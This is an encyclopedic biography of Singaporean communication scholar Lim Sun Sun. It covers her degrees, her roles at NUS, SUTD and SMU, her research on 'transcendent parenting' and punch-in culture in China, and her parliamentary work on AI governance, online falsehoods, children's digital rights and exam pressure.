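# Lim Sun Sun: communication scholar, university leader and Nominated Member of Parliament in Singapore

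## Education and university posts

Lim Sun Sun is a Singaporean communication scholar who studies how digital technology affects homes and workplaces. She is a professor at Singapore Management University (SMU) and its vice president responsible for ties with companies, start-ups and universities abroad. She previously held posts at two other Singaporean universities. Many Singaporeans know her from her monthly technology column in *The Straits Times*, the country's main English-language newspaper, and from her time in Parliament. She served from 2018 to 2020 as a Nominated Member, one of a handful of members who belong to no party and are appointed rather than elected. Academics know her for her research on family life, especially the book *Transcendent Parenting* (2020), about parents who stay on duty through their phones at all hours.

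### Degrees and doctoral thesis

Lim studied at the National University of Singapore (NUS) from 1991 to 1995 and graduated with a Bachelor of Social Science (Honours). She then earned two degrees in media and communication from the London School of Economics (LSE), a master's with distinction in 1998 and a doctorate in 2003. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) and SMU's faculty profile, *Sun Sun LIM*, give the same years. A Raffles Rothschilds Chevening Scholarship supported her in London, according to SMU (2022). Chevening, the British government's scholarship scheme for students from abroad, normally pays for a one-year master's course, so the award may not have covered her doctorate, though SMU does not specify.

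Lim wrote her LSE thesis, *Internet shopping - A taxonomy of consumer online actions*, when buying things on a website was still a novelty. She took a theory from the psychology of work, in which a person pursues a goal through a chain of smaller actions, and applied it to shoppers. To identify those actions, she used self-confrontation interviews, in which the researcher plays back a record of what someone has just done and asks that person to explain it. From the interviews she identified typical habits, such as doing several things at once and feeling swamped by information.

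She then turned the findings into a questionnaire and used cluster analysis to group respondents by how similar their answers were. These groups became her typology of online shoppers. Finally, she judged how well the design of retail websites in four product and service categories suited the habits she had found. An article on the interview method came out in 2002, before she had finished the degree.

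She soon stopped studying shopping but remained interested in watching people use technology. More than twenty years later, in an interview with Roy Choudhury (2025), *Sun Sun Lim, VP (Partnerships and Engagement)*, she described herself as an ethnographer whose research had taken her into homes across Asia.

### National University of Singapore, 2003 to 2016

Lim joined the NUS Department of Communications and New Media as an assistant professor in 2003, the year she received her doctorate. NUS promoted her to associate professor with tenure in 2010, and she held that rank until she left in 2016. In her *Message from Vice President, Partnerships & Engagement*, Lim says she spent fourteen years on the faculty, which matches these dates if 2003 and 2016 both count as full years.

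Lim took on administrative work early, serving as the department's graduate coordinator from 2006 to 2008 and then as its deputy head until 2011, when she was also acting head. From 2014 to 2016 she was assistant dean for research at the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences and headed the Singapore Research Nexus, the faculty's platform for research about Singapore.

Lim lists nine doctoral and fourteen master's students whom she supervised up to the end of 2022, without separating those at NUS from those at her next university. Some chose subjects close to her own research. One wrote about Filipino mothers who worked in Singapore and raised teenagers in the Philippines from a distance, and another about Indonesian Muslim mothers supervising their children's television and internet use. Others wrote on less closely related subjects, such as online election campaigning in the Philippines and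 the portrayal of women in video games. Lim taught in the "flipped" format, in which students go through the lecture material beforehand and spend class time working on it. The faculty gave her a prize for this in 2015, the last of eight teaching awards that later biographies mention, all from her time at NUS.

### Singapore University of Technology and Design, 2017 to 2022

In 2017 Lim became a tenured full professor at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) and head of its humanities, arts and social sciences cluster. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped to establish SUTD in 2009 and collaborated with it for its first seven years. SUTD's undergraduates take degrees in architecture, engineering, computing and related design fields, through divisions that the university calls "pillars". The humanities cluster is separate from the pillars and teaches students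 from all of them.

The subjects still make up 22 per cent of the curriculum, compared with 25 per cent at MIT, according to Gornall and Bhattacharyya (2022) in *Digital Humanities Inside Out*. The two, who both taught in Lim's cluster, attribute the difference to the requirements of Singapore's engineering accreditation board. SUTD tells applicants that students must complete seven of the cluster's subjects to graduate. A humanities course built on great books and a social science course on behaviour, culture and society are compulsory, and students choose the other five.

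Engineers have to study these subjects, according to the cluster's brochure, SUTD's *Humanities, Arts and Social Sciences*, because "everything we do is human-centric" and designers should understand the world before they design it. Lim argued along similar lines with Roland Bouffanais, an SUTD engineer, in The Straits Times' *Let's get poetic about the wonders of an engineering education* (2019). Most of that article defends engineering. They regretted that top students were drifting to law and business, and that the public had come to blame technologists for disinformation, lost privacy and much else. Near the end, they wrote that exposure to the humanities can make engineers "more conscious and conscientious" about the effects of what they build. The claim is plausible, but they offered no evidence about how graduates with such training behave.

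Sources use different titles for Lim's post at SUTD. The university used "Head" in *Prof Lim Sun Sun nominated as NMP* (2018), and its 2023–2024 annual report calls a later holder of the post, the psychologist Yow Wei Quin, "Head of Cluster". The South China Morning Post's author page, *Sun Sun Lim*, uses "Dean". Lim combined the two as "Head of Cluster (Dean)" in her curriculum vitae and in *Professor Lim Sun Sun*, a profile she wrote while at SUTD. "Head of Cluster" is the title to cite, but "Dean" explains the role to outsiders, because a dean usually runs the humanities faculty at a conventional university. Lim says she held the post for six years, but it was slightly less, since she started at SMU on 1 December 2022.

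The head is responsible for the cluster's teaching and its academic staff, whose fields range from philosophy and anthropology to theatre. SUTD currently lists two associate heads under the head, one for education and one for research and faculty affairs. The annual report lists the head as part of the university's senior management.

#### Two new minors

Lim says that in 2017 she took over a curriculum of "traditional liberal arts" and refocused it on where the humanities and social sciences overlap with science and engineering. The most tangible result was two new minors, or secondary specialisms within a degree.

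The first, Design, Technology and Society, teaches students to examine the social side of design using methods from fields such as sociology, history and psychology. According to SUTD's *Design, Technology and Society Minor*, students first complete the compulsory social science course, then take a core course called "Interventions in Design, Technology, and Society" and four electives. The long list of electives currently includes "AI & Society", "Designing Digital Technology for Children and Teens" and a course on the history of nuclear strategy.

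Students in the other minor, Digital Humanities, use computation to study culture and also look critically at computation itself. It too consists of an introductory course and four electives. Every SUTD student already has to choose five subjects beyond the compulsory pair, so a student who plans well can earn either minor with no extra courses. The minors gave students a way to connect those five choices, which fits Lim's stated purpose of letting engineering and architecture students deal with issues such as AI ethics in a "more coherent fashion".

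Gornall and Bhattacharyya report that most students in the Digital Humanities minor came from computer science and engineering systems and had almost no background in the humanities beyond the compulsory course. The students kept asking what humanities research was. Textbooks helped little because they were written for humanities students, who were expected to know already. The two lecturers therefore began to rebuild the introductory course around the things humanities scholars do, matching each with a computational method. Students might first discuss how the words or colours of a work shape their reading of it, then count words or pixels to see what counting captures and what it misses. Later they compared the themes they had noticed in a group of texts with the topics a statistical model found there.

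In one of the more ambitious projects, students trained a program to recognise positive and negative feeling in Singlish, the local form of English, because existing tools had been trained only on British and American text. Other projects ran out of time because students had about a month and often had to assemble their own data first. Many students could program better than the people grading them, and some instructors were uneasy about grading work that used methods they did not fully understand.

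It is less clear how much of this was Lim's doing. In her curriculum vitae, she says she introduced both minors. Gornall and Bhattacharyya connect the change of direction with the end of the MIT collaboration in 2017, and describe the Digital Humanities programme as their own work and that of their colleagues. They thank Lim for comments on a draft of the article but do not otherwise discuss her part. SUTD was also adding programmes well beyond her cluster, and in one round announced five new minors, two new master's programmes and a plan for undergraduates to take a subject in artificial intelligence, data analytics or machine learning. Most likely, Lim set the direction and backed the minors as head, while her colleagues designed much of the teaching. She also promoted digital humanities in public, and opened SUTD's first symposium on the field with a talk on why the university suited that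 kind of research.

The minors continued after she left. In 2022 the Digital Humanities minor was still the only one of its kind in Singapore. SUTD's *How to apply for Minor in Digital Humanities* (2025) covers both minors and newer ones in psychology and business management and in human-centred design.

Lim also co-convened a master's programme in urban science, policy and planning. During these years her research expanded from the home to the workplace. A grant of about S$2.1 million from Singapore's Social Science Research Council, for 2018 to 2021, supported her research on how industries and their workers cope with digital disruption.

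### Singapore Management University, from December 2022

SMU announced on 18 November 2022 that Lim would become its Vice President, Partnerships and Engagement, from 1 December. SMU described the position as a new role. It was part of the university's SMU 2025 strategy, whose priority areas were digital transformation, sustainable living and growth in Asia. The university also wanted to be what it calls an "Engaged City University", working closely with the businesses and institutions around it. Its president, Lily Kong, linked the appointment to a larger international presence and more partnerships with industry.

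Lim took charge of four offices, whose work SMU describes as follows:

- The Office of Industry Engagement connects companies, government agencies and professional associations with the university's talent and research.
- The Institute of Innovation and Entrepreneurship supports start-ups by students and academic staff, with teaching, mentoring and access to resources.
- The International Office builds partnerships with universities in other countries.
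- The Office of Overseas Centres carries SMU's international strategy into Asia and supports students, staff and partners in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam.

At SUTD, Lim looked after a teaching staff and a curriculum, whereas a vice president for partnerships mostly brings other people together, and her success depends on what they then do. SMU's description of the four offices explains their purposes but gives no figures for partnerships, start-ups or money raised, so it is little help in judging what they have achieved under her. When Roy Choudhury asked about her most impactful project of the year, Lim named a collection of her newspaper essays and said that she looks for "qualitative shifts" in how teachers, parents and policymakers think about technology.

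Lim received a tenured professorship of communication and technology in SMU's College of Integrative Studies along with the vice-presidency. She has since become Lee Kong Chian Professor, a chair named after a Singaporean businessman and philanthropist. SMU's profile of her gives no starting date for the chair, but conference biographies suggest 2024 or the first months of 2025. Women's Forum's *Sun Sun Lim* (2024) lists her only as "Professor", while Informa Connect's *Professor Sun Sun Lim* (2025), the biography for an event on 28 and 29 May 2025, includes the chair. This dating is approximate because organisers often reuse old text, and the heading of the 2025 biography still carries her earlier title.

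SMU's faculty profile lists Lim as both vice president and Lee Kong Chian Professor, and in 2025 she told Roy Choudhury that she held the same two titles. The latest dated record of her vice presidency is GSIC's *Presentation by Singapore Management University (SMU)*, the programme of a sports-technology summit held at SMU on 21 May 2026. It lists her as vice president for partnerships but misspells her name as "Lim San San".

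## Research on technology in family life

Lim began studying families soon after she joined NUS in 2003. Broadband and mobile phones were spreading quickly in Singapore, and she saw people in food courts and on trains who seemed more absorbed in their devices than in each other. She described this to a former student, San Pascual (2022), in *A responsive and mindful voice from the academe*. She studied households first in Singapore, then in China and in South Korea, which led Asia in broadband at the time. At first she examined how families fit new devices into the home, and later she wrote more about the extra work those devices bring parents.

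### How a household domesticates a technology

Much of this research uses the theory of technology domestication, which Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley set out in British media research in 1992. They argued that a household tames a new device by fitting it into its own habits and values, and that those habits change in the process. They rejected the view that a technology has fixed effects on whoever buys it. They called the household a "moral economy" because shared beliefs guide how its members spend their money and time.

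They divided domestication into four processes. A child's first smartphone can go through all of them:

- **Appropriation:** The family takes possession of the phone and gives it a meaning. The parents may see a safety device, while the child sees a way into friends' group chats.
- **Objectification:** The phone gets a place in the home, and that place reveals what the family values. Parents who have the child charge it in the living room overnight are putting supervision ahead of privacy.
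- **Incorporation:** The phone becomes part of the daily routine and rules grow up around it, such as no messages during homework.
- **Conversion:** The phone connects the household with the world outside. The child may gain standing among classmates, and the parents start comparing rules with other parents.

Lim (2015) gave an example of conversion in a blog post for the LSE. A low-paid Indian worker in Cambodia saved up to buy a mobile phone for his wife back home, and the phone raised her status among her in-laws.

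### Mothers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seoul

Researchers had applied the theory mostly to homes in Europe and North America. Lim wanted to know how it worked in societies where parents value exam results highly and children are expected to defer to their parents. In *The influence of social and cultural factors on mothers' domestication*, Lim and Soon (2010) asked what part Chinese and Korean mothers play in bringing technology into the home, how they use it in raising children, and how culture shapes both.

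The researchers studied 40 middle-class families, ten each in Beijing and Shanghai in 2004 and twenty in Seoul in 2006. They interviewed one parent and one child from each family separately, usually for 60 to 90 minutes, and photographed the devices and their locations. They found the families through personal contacts and then referrals. Only three fathers took part, so the article concentrates on the 37 mothers.

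These mothers felt responsible for almost everything their children did, so many gave up their own screen time. One in Seoul went online only before her daughter came home, so as not to tempt her. Mothers with jobs controlled the computer from a distance with passwords, content filters and locked-up internet cables. Those at home set time limits or watched in person. Mothers most often controlled mobile phones with a price plan or prepaid card that limited use. Some fathers thought this too strict, and one took his son to play at a gaming centre, which the mother strongly objected to.

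Half of the Korean mothers, or about nine women, admitted to secretly reading their children's text messages. One explained that she had known all her daughter's friends until the girl got her own phone. Several mothers found it easier to settle family arguments by text or e-mail than face to face. But being able to call their children at any time also gave mothers a new worry when they couldn't get through. A Beijing manager said that she had not thought about it before mobile phones, but now an unanswered call "stresses me to death". Lim and Soon called this "perpetual mothering", and Lim's later work grew out of the same observation.

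The study is stronger on how these mothers reasoned than on what sets Asian families apart. Lim and Soon cite research from Australia, Europe and Israel in which mothers also supervise more than fathers. They add the local reasoning behind the rules, including the Chinese idea of *guan*, or control, which parents and children understand as a form of care. They compared the families they interviewed with published studies and did not ask families elsewhere the same questions. The sample was also affluent and urban, and the two-year gap between the Chinese and Korean interviews makes it hard to compare the devices each group owned.

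*Mobile Communication and the Family* (2016), a collection Lim edited, tests the domestication approach on people her interviews in three rich cities had not included. Its chapters cover eight Asian countries, from Cambodia to South Korea, and include families split across borders and households with few devices. Tom McDonald wrote about phones and hopes for education in a rural Chinese town, while Rahayu and Lim studied how Indonesian Muslim mothers supervise internet use. Lim's opening chapter examines the asymmetries within Asian families as they adopt mobile phones.

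### Transcendent parenting

Lim used the phrase "transcendent parenting" in the title of a 2016 article and developed the idea in *Transcendent Parenting* (2020). She means that parents now have to transcend three limits, parenting across physical distance, in every online and offline setting their children enter, and at all hours. She describes practices that constant connection makes possible and encourages, even in parents who would prefer to do less. The better-known "helicopter parent", by contrast, hovers by temperament or conviction.

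For the book, she and her team interviewed 70 parents, who had 163 children between them, in their homes. Lim wrote in a February 2020 blog post, *When playground politics migrates online*, that most of the research took place in Singapore.

The clearest example is the WhatsApp group that parents in Singapore join for their child's class at the start of each school year. The groups are useful when a child has forgotten the spelling list or a parent is running late for pick-up. Parents also share tips about tuition and enrichment classes, which made some wonder whether their own children were falling behind. Quarrels that had started in the playground continued in the chat, with other parents taking sides. Some parents warned the group about a "difficult" child without knowing that the child's aggressive behaviour stemmed from a condition. Lim told San Pascual that many parents would have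 liked to leave but feared that their children would lose out. These parents muted the notifications and checked later for anything important.

School apps such as ClassDojo and online gradebooks also let parents follow their children's behaviour and marks almost in real time. In *Parenting perils of being always connected* (The Straits Times, 2020), Lim describes a mother who panicked whenever the teacher got in touch and questioned her son about each message until he began to withdraw from her. The mother then decided to give the messages less attention. A father e-mailed a teacher about a scuffle on the school field and attached a photograph of his son's "faint red marks and small bruise".

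Parents also kept watch with location trackers, cameras and social media, and some read their children's WhatsApp messages. The contact put pressure on children too. A 12-year-old who had done badly in a test texted her mother, heard nothing for hours and spent the rest of the school day worrying about what would happen to her.

Lim argues that digital media add to parents' duties by making contact easy. A parent who can see today's marks has to decide whether to act on them. Parents who can answer the teacher from the office feel obliged to do so, and posts about other people's children raise the standard for everyone in a group. The parents she met also kept their old duties, such as checking schoolbags every night. Her interviews are good evidence that parents feel this added work and of how it builds up, but they cannot separate the effect of phones from that of a school system in which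 families were already competing hard.

She presented both causes to the public in *How digital connections add stress for both parents and children*, which The Straits Times published on 19 December 2019, shortly before the book came out. Results had just been released for the national examination at the end of primary school and for Pisa, the international tests of 15-year-olds. Among the 15-year-olds in Singapore who took Pisa, 78 per cent said that failing made them doubt their plans for the future, and 72 per cent worried about what others would think. Lim also mentioned more than 300 parents who had queued overnight at an arts academy to get the best time slots for classes in which their children already had places.

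Against this background, she described the apps and chat groups as one more source of pressure. The figures show the conditions in which parents use the apps, but none of them concerns apps, so they do not prove that the apps cause the stress. She also raised the fear of failure in Parliament.

#### What Lim recommends

Lim often advises parents to hold back. She says they should not treat every school mark as a reason to act, and should let children sort out small problems with teachers and classmates themselves. She suggests that parents follow their children on social media to understand the platforms they use, but if they want to read private messages, they should discuss this with them first. She also advises parents to explain how quickly they can usually reply, so that a child does not mistake silence for anger.

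Lim asks schools to give parents' chat groups an honour code, and wants parents and teachers to agree on when to use the platforms and how soon to reply. She told San Pascual that teachers may need to personally contact parents who lack the time or skill to follow the apps. These proposals follow sensibly from the interviews, but Lim cites no trial showing that an honour code makes a chat group kinder.

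### How far the argument reaches

Lim calls the book's findings universal, though her study is based mainly on Singapore. An academic reviewer questioned that claim, but accepted the book's picture of parenting as constant and thought it useful for teaching. The reviewer wanted more on differences between Asian countries and social classes, and more on what parents and policymakers should do.

In an interview with Laddapong, *Sun Sun Lim on her book, Transcendent Parenting*, Lim discussed whether transcendent parenting is particular to middle-class Asia. She said it had "struck a chord" with audiences across Asia and Europe because middle-class parents everywhere are now connected and ambitious for their children. Audience reactions are weak evidence, since people who recognise a problem are more likely to come to a talk about it. Lim made a similar point to San Pascual, saying that the parents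 who most need her talks often do not attend.

Her reply also said little about working-class families. By 2022 she was calling the intensity of digital parenting "very much a socioeconomic status linked issue", because using all the platforms takes time, money and skill. The sociologist Teo You Yenn interviewed 92 Singaporean parents over three years for her book *Unease*. Most of them described their children as a set of educational problems to solve, according to The Sunday Times' *Not just 'kiasu'* (2026). ("Kiasu" is Singaporean slang for being afraid to lose out.) Mekong Review's *No one owes you a living* reports that Teo found this unease in families of every socioeconomic background. Her work suggests that the pressure reaches well beyond the middle class, but it does not establish that phones cause it.

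Laddapong also asked why Lim, who had earlier written about mothers, used gender-neutral language for most of the parents in the book. Lim replied that the choice was partly aspirational, and that inclusive language might encourage fathers to do their share. She accepted that mothers and fathers experience transcendent parenting "to unequal degrees", but the neutral language makes it hard for readers to see how large the difference is.

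### Punch-in culture in China

Lim's next large family study, with Yang Wang of NUS, was again about China. *Digital Parenting Burdens in China* (2024) opens with a study lamp whose two cameras let parents at the office or in another country watch their child do homework. It also describes a father who complained in a class chat in March 2023 that parents had "been assigned homework again" and was out of the group within 20 minutes.

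The chapter *Digitalisation of Family Life in China* (2024) describes 80 interviews that Lim and Wang held with 60 parents, mostly middle class and 56 of them mothers. They met 40 parents in Hangzhou in person between July and September 2019. In March and April 2020, during the Covid-19 lockdowns, they spoke online to 20 of them again and to 20 new parents in Beijing. They also asked parents to show them the apps on their phones and took screenshots, which they could compare with the parents' accounts.

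Lim and Wang's main finding in *Parental Accountability and Punch-In Culture* (2024) is what they call "punch-in" culture, after the time cards of hourly workers. Parents have to prove in a chat group or on a school platform that they have done what the teacher asked. They upload every page of a written assignment, recordings of a child reciting a text and videos of exercise routines. They acknowledge the teacher's notices and answer polls by copying a growing list of names and adding their own. If homework is late, the teacher may post the child's name where all the parents can see it. Mrs Fang, the mother of a nine-year-old, liked knowing what her daughter had to learn, but said that couples who both worked were often still punching in late at night.

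In Singapore, Lim had mostly described parents who felt unable to stop checking. In China, the school requires the checking and other parents can see who hasn't done it, so telling parents to relax will achieve much less. In *Digital Parenting Burdens and Family Wellbeing* (2024), Lim and Wang therefore direct more of their recommendations to institutions. They want schools to rethink public naming and to write to fathers as well as mothers. They also want app designers to let parents choose who sees their submissions and to send reminders at reasonable hours.

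Lim and Wang found that punching in was patchy in 2019 but routine at every level of schooling by 2020, when lockdown left schools little choice but to work through parents. The direct comparison depends on 20 Hangzhou parents whom they interviewed twice. They add that the habit continued, less intensely, after classrooms reopened. This is plausible, but the second round of interviews ended in April 2020, too early to show how long the habit would last. They also recruited only parents who already used such platforms, so the study cannot establish how common the practice is across China.

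Their claim that China is not unique is better supported. They cite research on parents' WhatsApp groups in Chile, where teachers also pressed parents who had not answered a poll, and on similar conflicts in Moscow. These studies support the narrower claim that class chats create work and friction in many countries. Lim presented the Chinese findings to Singaporean readers in a commentary in Singapore Management University's *As technology takes over education, should we be worried?* (2024).

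Her recent writing on families has mainly been for the general public, including a chapter in her 2025 essay collection *Humanising Technology*. In a Singapore government survey from February 2025, parents worried most about inappropriate content, followed by contact with strangers and cyberbullying, and more than half wanted more government help in managing their children's digital activities, as Mothership reported in *S'pore parents most worried about child's exposure to inappropriate content online* (2025). Lim has written more about the demands technology places on parents than about such risks to children. In a commentary that October, Chew and Lim (2025) discussed both, advising families to care more about the quality of screen time than the number of minutes and arguing that parents should not have to guide children alone while platforms escape responsibility for their designs.

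## Service in Parliament, 2018 to 2020

Lim raised several of these concerns in Parliament as a Nominated Member of Parliament (NMP) from September 2018 to June 2020. She could speak, question ministers and vote on most laws, but she had no party's backing. Her achievements there depended largely on how ministers answered her.

### How the NMP scheme works

Singapore has had Nominated Members of Parliament (NMPs), who represent no constituency, since 1990. Parliament can have up to nine at a time. Members of the public and groups such as universities, unions and business associations put forward names. A parliamentary committee chaired by the Speaker chooses among them, and the president appoints those chosen. A term lasts up to two and a half years and can be renewed.

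Nominated members can vote on ordinary laws, but the Constitution bars them from voting on constitutional amendments, the budget and other money bills, motions of no confidence and the removal of the president.

Supporters of the scheme mainly argue that it gives Parliament independent views and expertise from people who would never stand for election. The main objection is that NMPs help to make laws although voters can neither elect nor remove them. The Workers' Party, the largest opposition party, has called for the scheme's abolition on these grounds. Critics also object that members of the ruling People's Action Party (PAP) dominate the committee that selects NMPs. The issue mattered more in 2018 because the elected opposition was so small. The Workers' Party had six elected MPs and three seats that Singapore reserves for the best-performing losing candidates, so there were as many NMPs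 as opposition members.

### Appointment and aims

The selection committee announced Lim and eight others as Nominated Members of Parliament on 17 September 2018, and President Halimah Yacob was to appoint them formally on 26 September, according to Today's *Paralympic swimmer Yip Pin Xiu is youngest among 9 NMPs* (2018). The others included a port workers' union leader, the chairman of a restaurant chain, a labour economist and the director of the Singapore Chinese Orchestra. At the time, Lim was head of humanities at SUTD.

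She planned to speak about how digital technology was changing the workplace, whether citizens were ready for it, and gender diversity in the technology sector. SUTD reported that she also named media literacy and new challenges in education, and hoped to be a "balanced and rational voice". Most of these subjects came directly from her academic work.

She occasionally went beyond them. In January 2019 Singapore was in a dispute with Malaysia over airspace and the sea boundary off Tuas, in western Singapore. Most members who submitted questions to the foreign minister for the 14 January sitting asked about ships, aircraft and maritime law. Lim asked how Singapore was safeguarding its food and water and its supply of workers from Malaysia, according to Parliament of Singapore's *Revised Order Paper* (2019). Singapore buys much of its water from Malaysia, and many Malaysians work in the city,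 so a worsening dispute could have affected daily life there.

Her term ended about nine months early, when the president dissolved Parliament on 23 June 2020 for a general election in July.

### Promoting the AI governance framework

Lim's first budget debate as an NMP was in early 2019. During the Committee of Supply, the stage at which members question each ministry about its plans, a member who wants to raise a subject formally proposes a symbolic $100 cut to the relevant ministry's budget. The proposal gives the member a few minutes to speak, and by custom the member withdraws it after the minister replies.

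Parliament of Singapore's *Order Paper Supplement* (2019) for 28 February lists "Proposed Model AI Governance Framework" and "Digital Readiness Blueprint" among Lim's subjects for the Ministry of Communications and Information. She also submitted "Efficacy of SkillsFuture Programmes", on the national scheme that supports adult training, for the education ministry. These subjects closely matched the aims she had announced five months earlier.

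The government had launched the Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 as voluntary guidance for private organisations. Its two principles were that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should put people's interests first. It asked companies to act in four areas:

- **Internal governance:** Make particular people responsible for the company's use of AI, train them, and monitor the risks.
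- **Human involvement:** Decide how far a person should control each kind of decision, based on how likely harm is and how serious it would be. An online shop can let software recommend products unaided, while a doctor who uses AI to suggest diagnoses should make the final decision.
- **Operations:** Know where the data came from, check it for bias, and keep records that allow the company to explain how a system reached its results.
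- **Customer relations:** Tell customers when the company uses AI and give them a way to ask questions or raise concerns.

S. Iswaran, the communications minister, replied on 4 March. Another member, Vikram Nair, had asked about AI ethics in general, but Iswaran answered Lim only on how the ministry would get companies to adopt the framework, which suggests that she had pressed him on this. He said that the ministry was working with the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, the regulators of individual industries, trade associations and chambers of commerce (Iswaran, 2019, *Response by Minister S Iswaran at the Committee of Supply Debate*). OpenGov Asia reported that the government had set up the council to help develop ethics standards and governance frameworks.

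It was sensible to ask about adoption, because a voluntary framework has no effect on a company that ignores it. Iswaran promised to promote the framework but gave no target for how many companies should use it and did not say how the ministry would measure adoption. Of the partners he named, the industry regulators probably had the most influence, since a bank or hospital has good reason to follow advice that its own regulator supports. The government issued a second edition in January 2020, with a self-assessment guide and a collection of company examples. These made the guidance easier to use, but it remained voluntary.

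Iswaran left most of the reply on digital readiness to a colleague, but he announced a pledge under which organisations commit to helping Singaporeans learn and use technology. He said that more than 270 had already signed. Volunteers at the government's Digital Clinics had helped more than 4,000 people with their mobile devices since 2017. These figures don't measure how much anyone learned.

### The vote on online falsehoods

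Two months later, Parliament debated the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill, the most disputed technology law of Lim's term. The bill allowed ministers to order the correction or removal of false online statements when they judged this to be in the public interest. The maximum penalties were ten years in prison or a fine of S$1 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore passes fake news law amid freedom-of-speech fears* (2019).

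The Workers' Party wanted courts to decide what was false, because ministers could use the law to silence their critics. K. Shanmugam, the law minister, answered that falsehoods spread within hours and that nobody could guarantee a court ruling that quickly. People could still appeal to the minister and then to the High Court. Some academics had written to the education minister because they feared the law might apply to their research. Tham (2019) reported in *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill was passed* that the education minister assured them it would not apply to criticism based on facts.

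Three of Lim's fellow NMPs, Anthea Ong, Irene Quay and Walter Theseira, tried to limit the ministers' powers. One of their amendments would have required a minister's order to specify the public interest at stake and, as far as practicable, to set out the true facts or the evidence that a statement was false. Lim's name is not on the notice of that amendment in the Parliament of Singapore's *Order Paper Supplement* (2019) for 7 May.

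The bill passed on 8 May 2019 by 72 votes to 9. All nine votes against came from the Workers' Party, and the three NMPs behind the amendments were the only members to abstain, according to Mothership's *Fake news law passed by 72 to 9 votes, with 3 abstentions* (2019). Lim therefore either voted for the bill or missed the vote. The Edge Singapore reported that the 72 included NMPs, but Parliament had about 100 members and only 84 voted or abstained, so she may have been absent. Whether she voted for the bill matters in judging her record, because media literacy was one of her stated aims and this was the main law of her term on what people read online.

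### Children's digital rights

In September 2019 Parliament amended the Children and Young Persons Act, which deals mainly with abused and neglected children, families in conflict and young offenders. Among other changes, it extended the ban on identifying young offenders in reports of court proceedings, which had stopped at 16, to those under 18. Lim welcomed this the following week in an SUTD article, *Protecting the digital rights of the young in Internet-saturated Singapore*. She had supported confidentiality for young offenders in a newspaper commentary four years earlier, because it helps them return to ordinary life.

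Her main point was that the Act still did not explicitly provide for children's rights online, by which she meant their privacy, their safety and an education that prepares them to use the internet well. A Google survey that year had found that children in Singapore got their first connected device at eight, two years earlier than the global average. Lim was especially concerned about companies that collect children's data for profit and use it to keep them online longer.

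Her main example was VTech, which makes electronic toys. Its Kid Connect app, which children used with the toys, collected names, contact details, photographs and audio recordings without telling parents or asking for their consent. The company had secured the data poorly, and hackers got in. In January 2018 VTech agreed to pay US$650,000 to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator. Lim called VTech an American company, but its headquarters are in Hong Kong. Her example still holds, and a foreign company selling toys to American families is arguably closer to Singapore's situation, where many of the services children use come from abroad.

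She also discussed content that promotes self-harm. The family of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who had taken her own life, blamed material she had seen on Instagram, which had since promised to hide such content behind warning screens. Lim acknowledged that there had been no comparable high-profile case in Singapore, but thought young people there faced the same risks.

Lim wanted new requirements for companies to be more open about the data they collect, particularly from children. She said they should write their terms and conditions in language children can understand and do more to support digital literacy education. She also proposed a national framework to coordinate the work of different ministries, as a United Nations committee on children's rights had recommended to all countries in 2014. She thought Singapore might later need to write children's digital rights into law.

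Lim argued that companies profit from children's attention and leave parents and schools to manage the consequences, a problem she knew well from her research on families. Her proposals were milder than her American example suggests. The American regulator could act against VTech because federal law requires companies to get a parent's permission before collecting data from children under 13. Lim did not ask for a similar rule in Singapore. Readable terms would help a teenager more than a seven-year-old, who cannot sensibly agree to data collection however simply a company explains it. A coordinating framework would help ministries work together, but would not by itself give families a way to make a company change its practices.

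Singapore has since introduced some of these protections, mostly through other laws. In 2022 Parliament empowered the media regulator to order social media services to block seriously harmful content, including material that encourages self-harm. A code of practice now requires the largest services to take extra measures to protect children. In March 2024 the Personal Data Protection Commission issued advisory guidelines on how it interprets the existing data protection law. Under them, companies should explain their data practices in language that children can readily understand and get a parent's consent for those under 13. The guidelines come close to Lim's proposal for readable terms and add the consent rule that she had left out. Many other people had been asking for such measures, so the changes cannot be credited to her article.

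### Fear of failure in schools

Lim's longest-running subject in these years was pressure at school. Days after her appointment was announced, the education minister, Ong Ye Kung, said schools would drop examinations for the first two years of primary school and several mid-year examinations for older pupils. Report books would no longer show a pupil's rank. Some parents feared that standards would fall, and Lim answered them in a Straits Times article, *Dispelling 3 fallacies about examinations* (2018).

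She argued that teaching to the test produces pupils who memorise impressive phrases for their compositions and forget what they learned after the examination. Teachers could find out what pupils do not understand from classwork, small ungraded tests and educational games. She also distinguished wanting to do well in an examination, which fades afterwards, from wanting to learn. The distinction is useful, but her claim that the system mainly trains test-takers is harder to accept. As she noted, Singapore had come top in the last round of the Pisa tests, and its students had also led in solving problems together, which is difficult to learn by rote. Her better evidence was an international study which found that Singaporean students were significantly more anxious about tests and grades than students elsewhere.

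Lim used the next Pisa results, published in December 2019, in her newspaper article that month. Across the countries of the OECD, which runs the tests, an average of 54 per cent of students said that failing made them doubt their plans, and 56 per cent said that it made them worry about what others would think. The shares in Singapore were well above both averages. Lim then raised the subject in Parliament.

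She did so in an adjournment motion, in which one member speaks on a chosen subject at the end of a sitting and a minister replies. The member can develop an argument at greater length than in a question, but Parliament does not vote on any proposal. Her motion on 3 February 2020 was titled "Why Fear the Fear of Failure? – Imperatives for Refining our Education System", according to The Online Citizen's *Parliamentary questions for 3 February 2020* (2020). Parliament was also due to debate six bills and take several questions about a new virus in Wuhan at that sitting.

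#### The ministry's reply

In its *Response to the Adjournment Motion* (2020), the Ministry of Education (MOE) agreed with much of what Lim wanted. It accepted that too much fear of failure makes students anxious and unwilling to take risks, and thanked her for supporting its reforms. But it disagreed about what the Pisa figures meant, saying, "We don't always have to fear the 'fear of failure'." It noted that students in Singapore also had more confidence in their ability to get things done than those in other top-performing school systems, so their fear might reflect ambition and high expectations.

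This interpretation is reasonable, but fear of failure may still make students unhappy even if it accompanies ambition, as the ministry suggested. A student can be confident of passing and still dread the consequences of failing, especially when results decide which school comes next. The ministry also compared students' confidence only with that in other high-scoring systems, several of which are also known for academic pressure. The OECD's analysis of the same tests gives both sides some support, since in most countries students who feared failure more scored higher in reading but were less satisfied with their lives.

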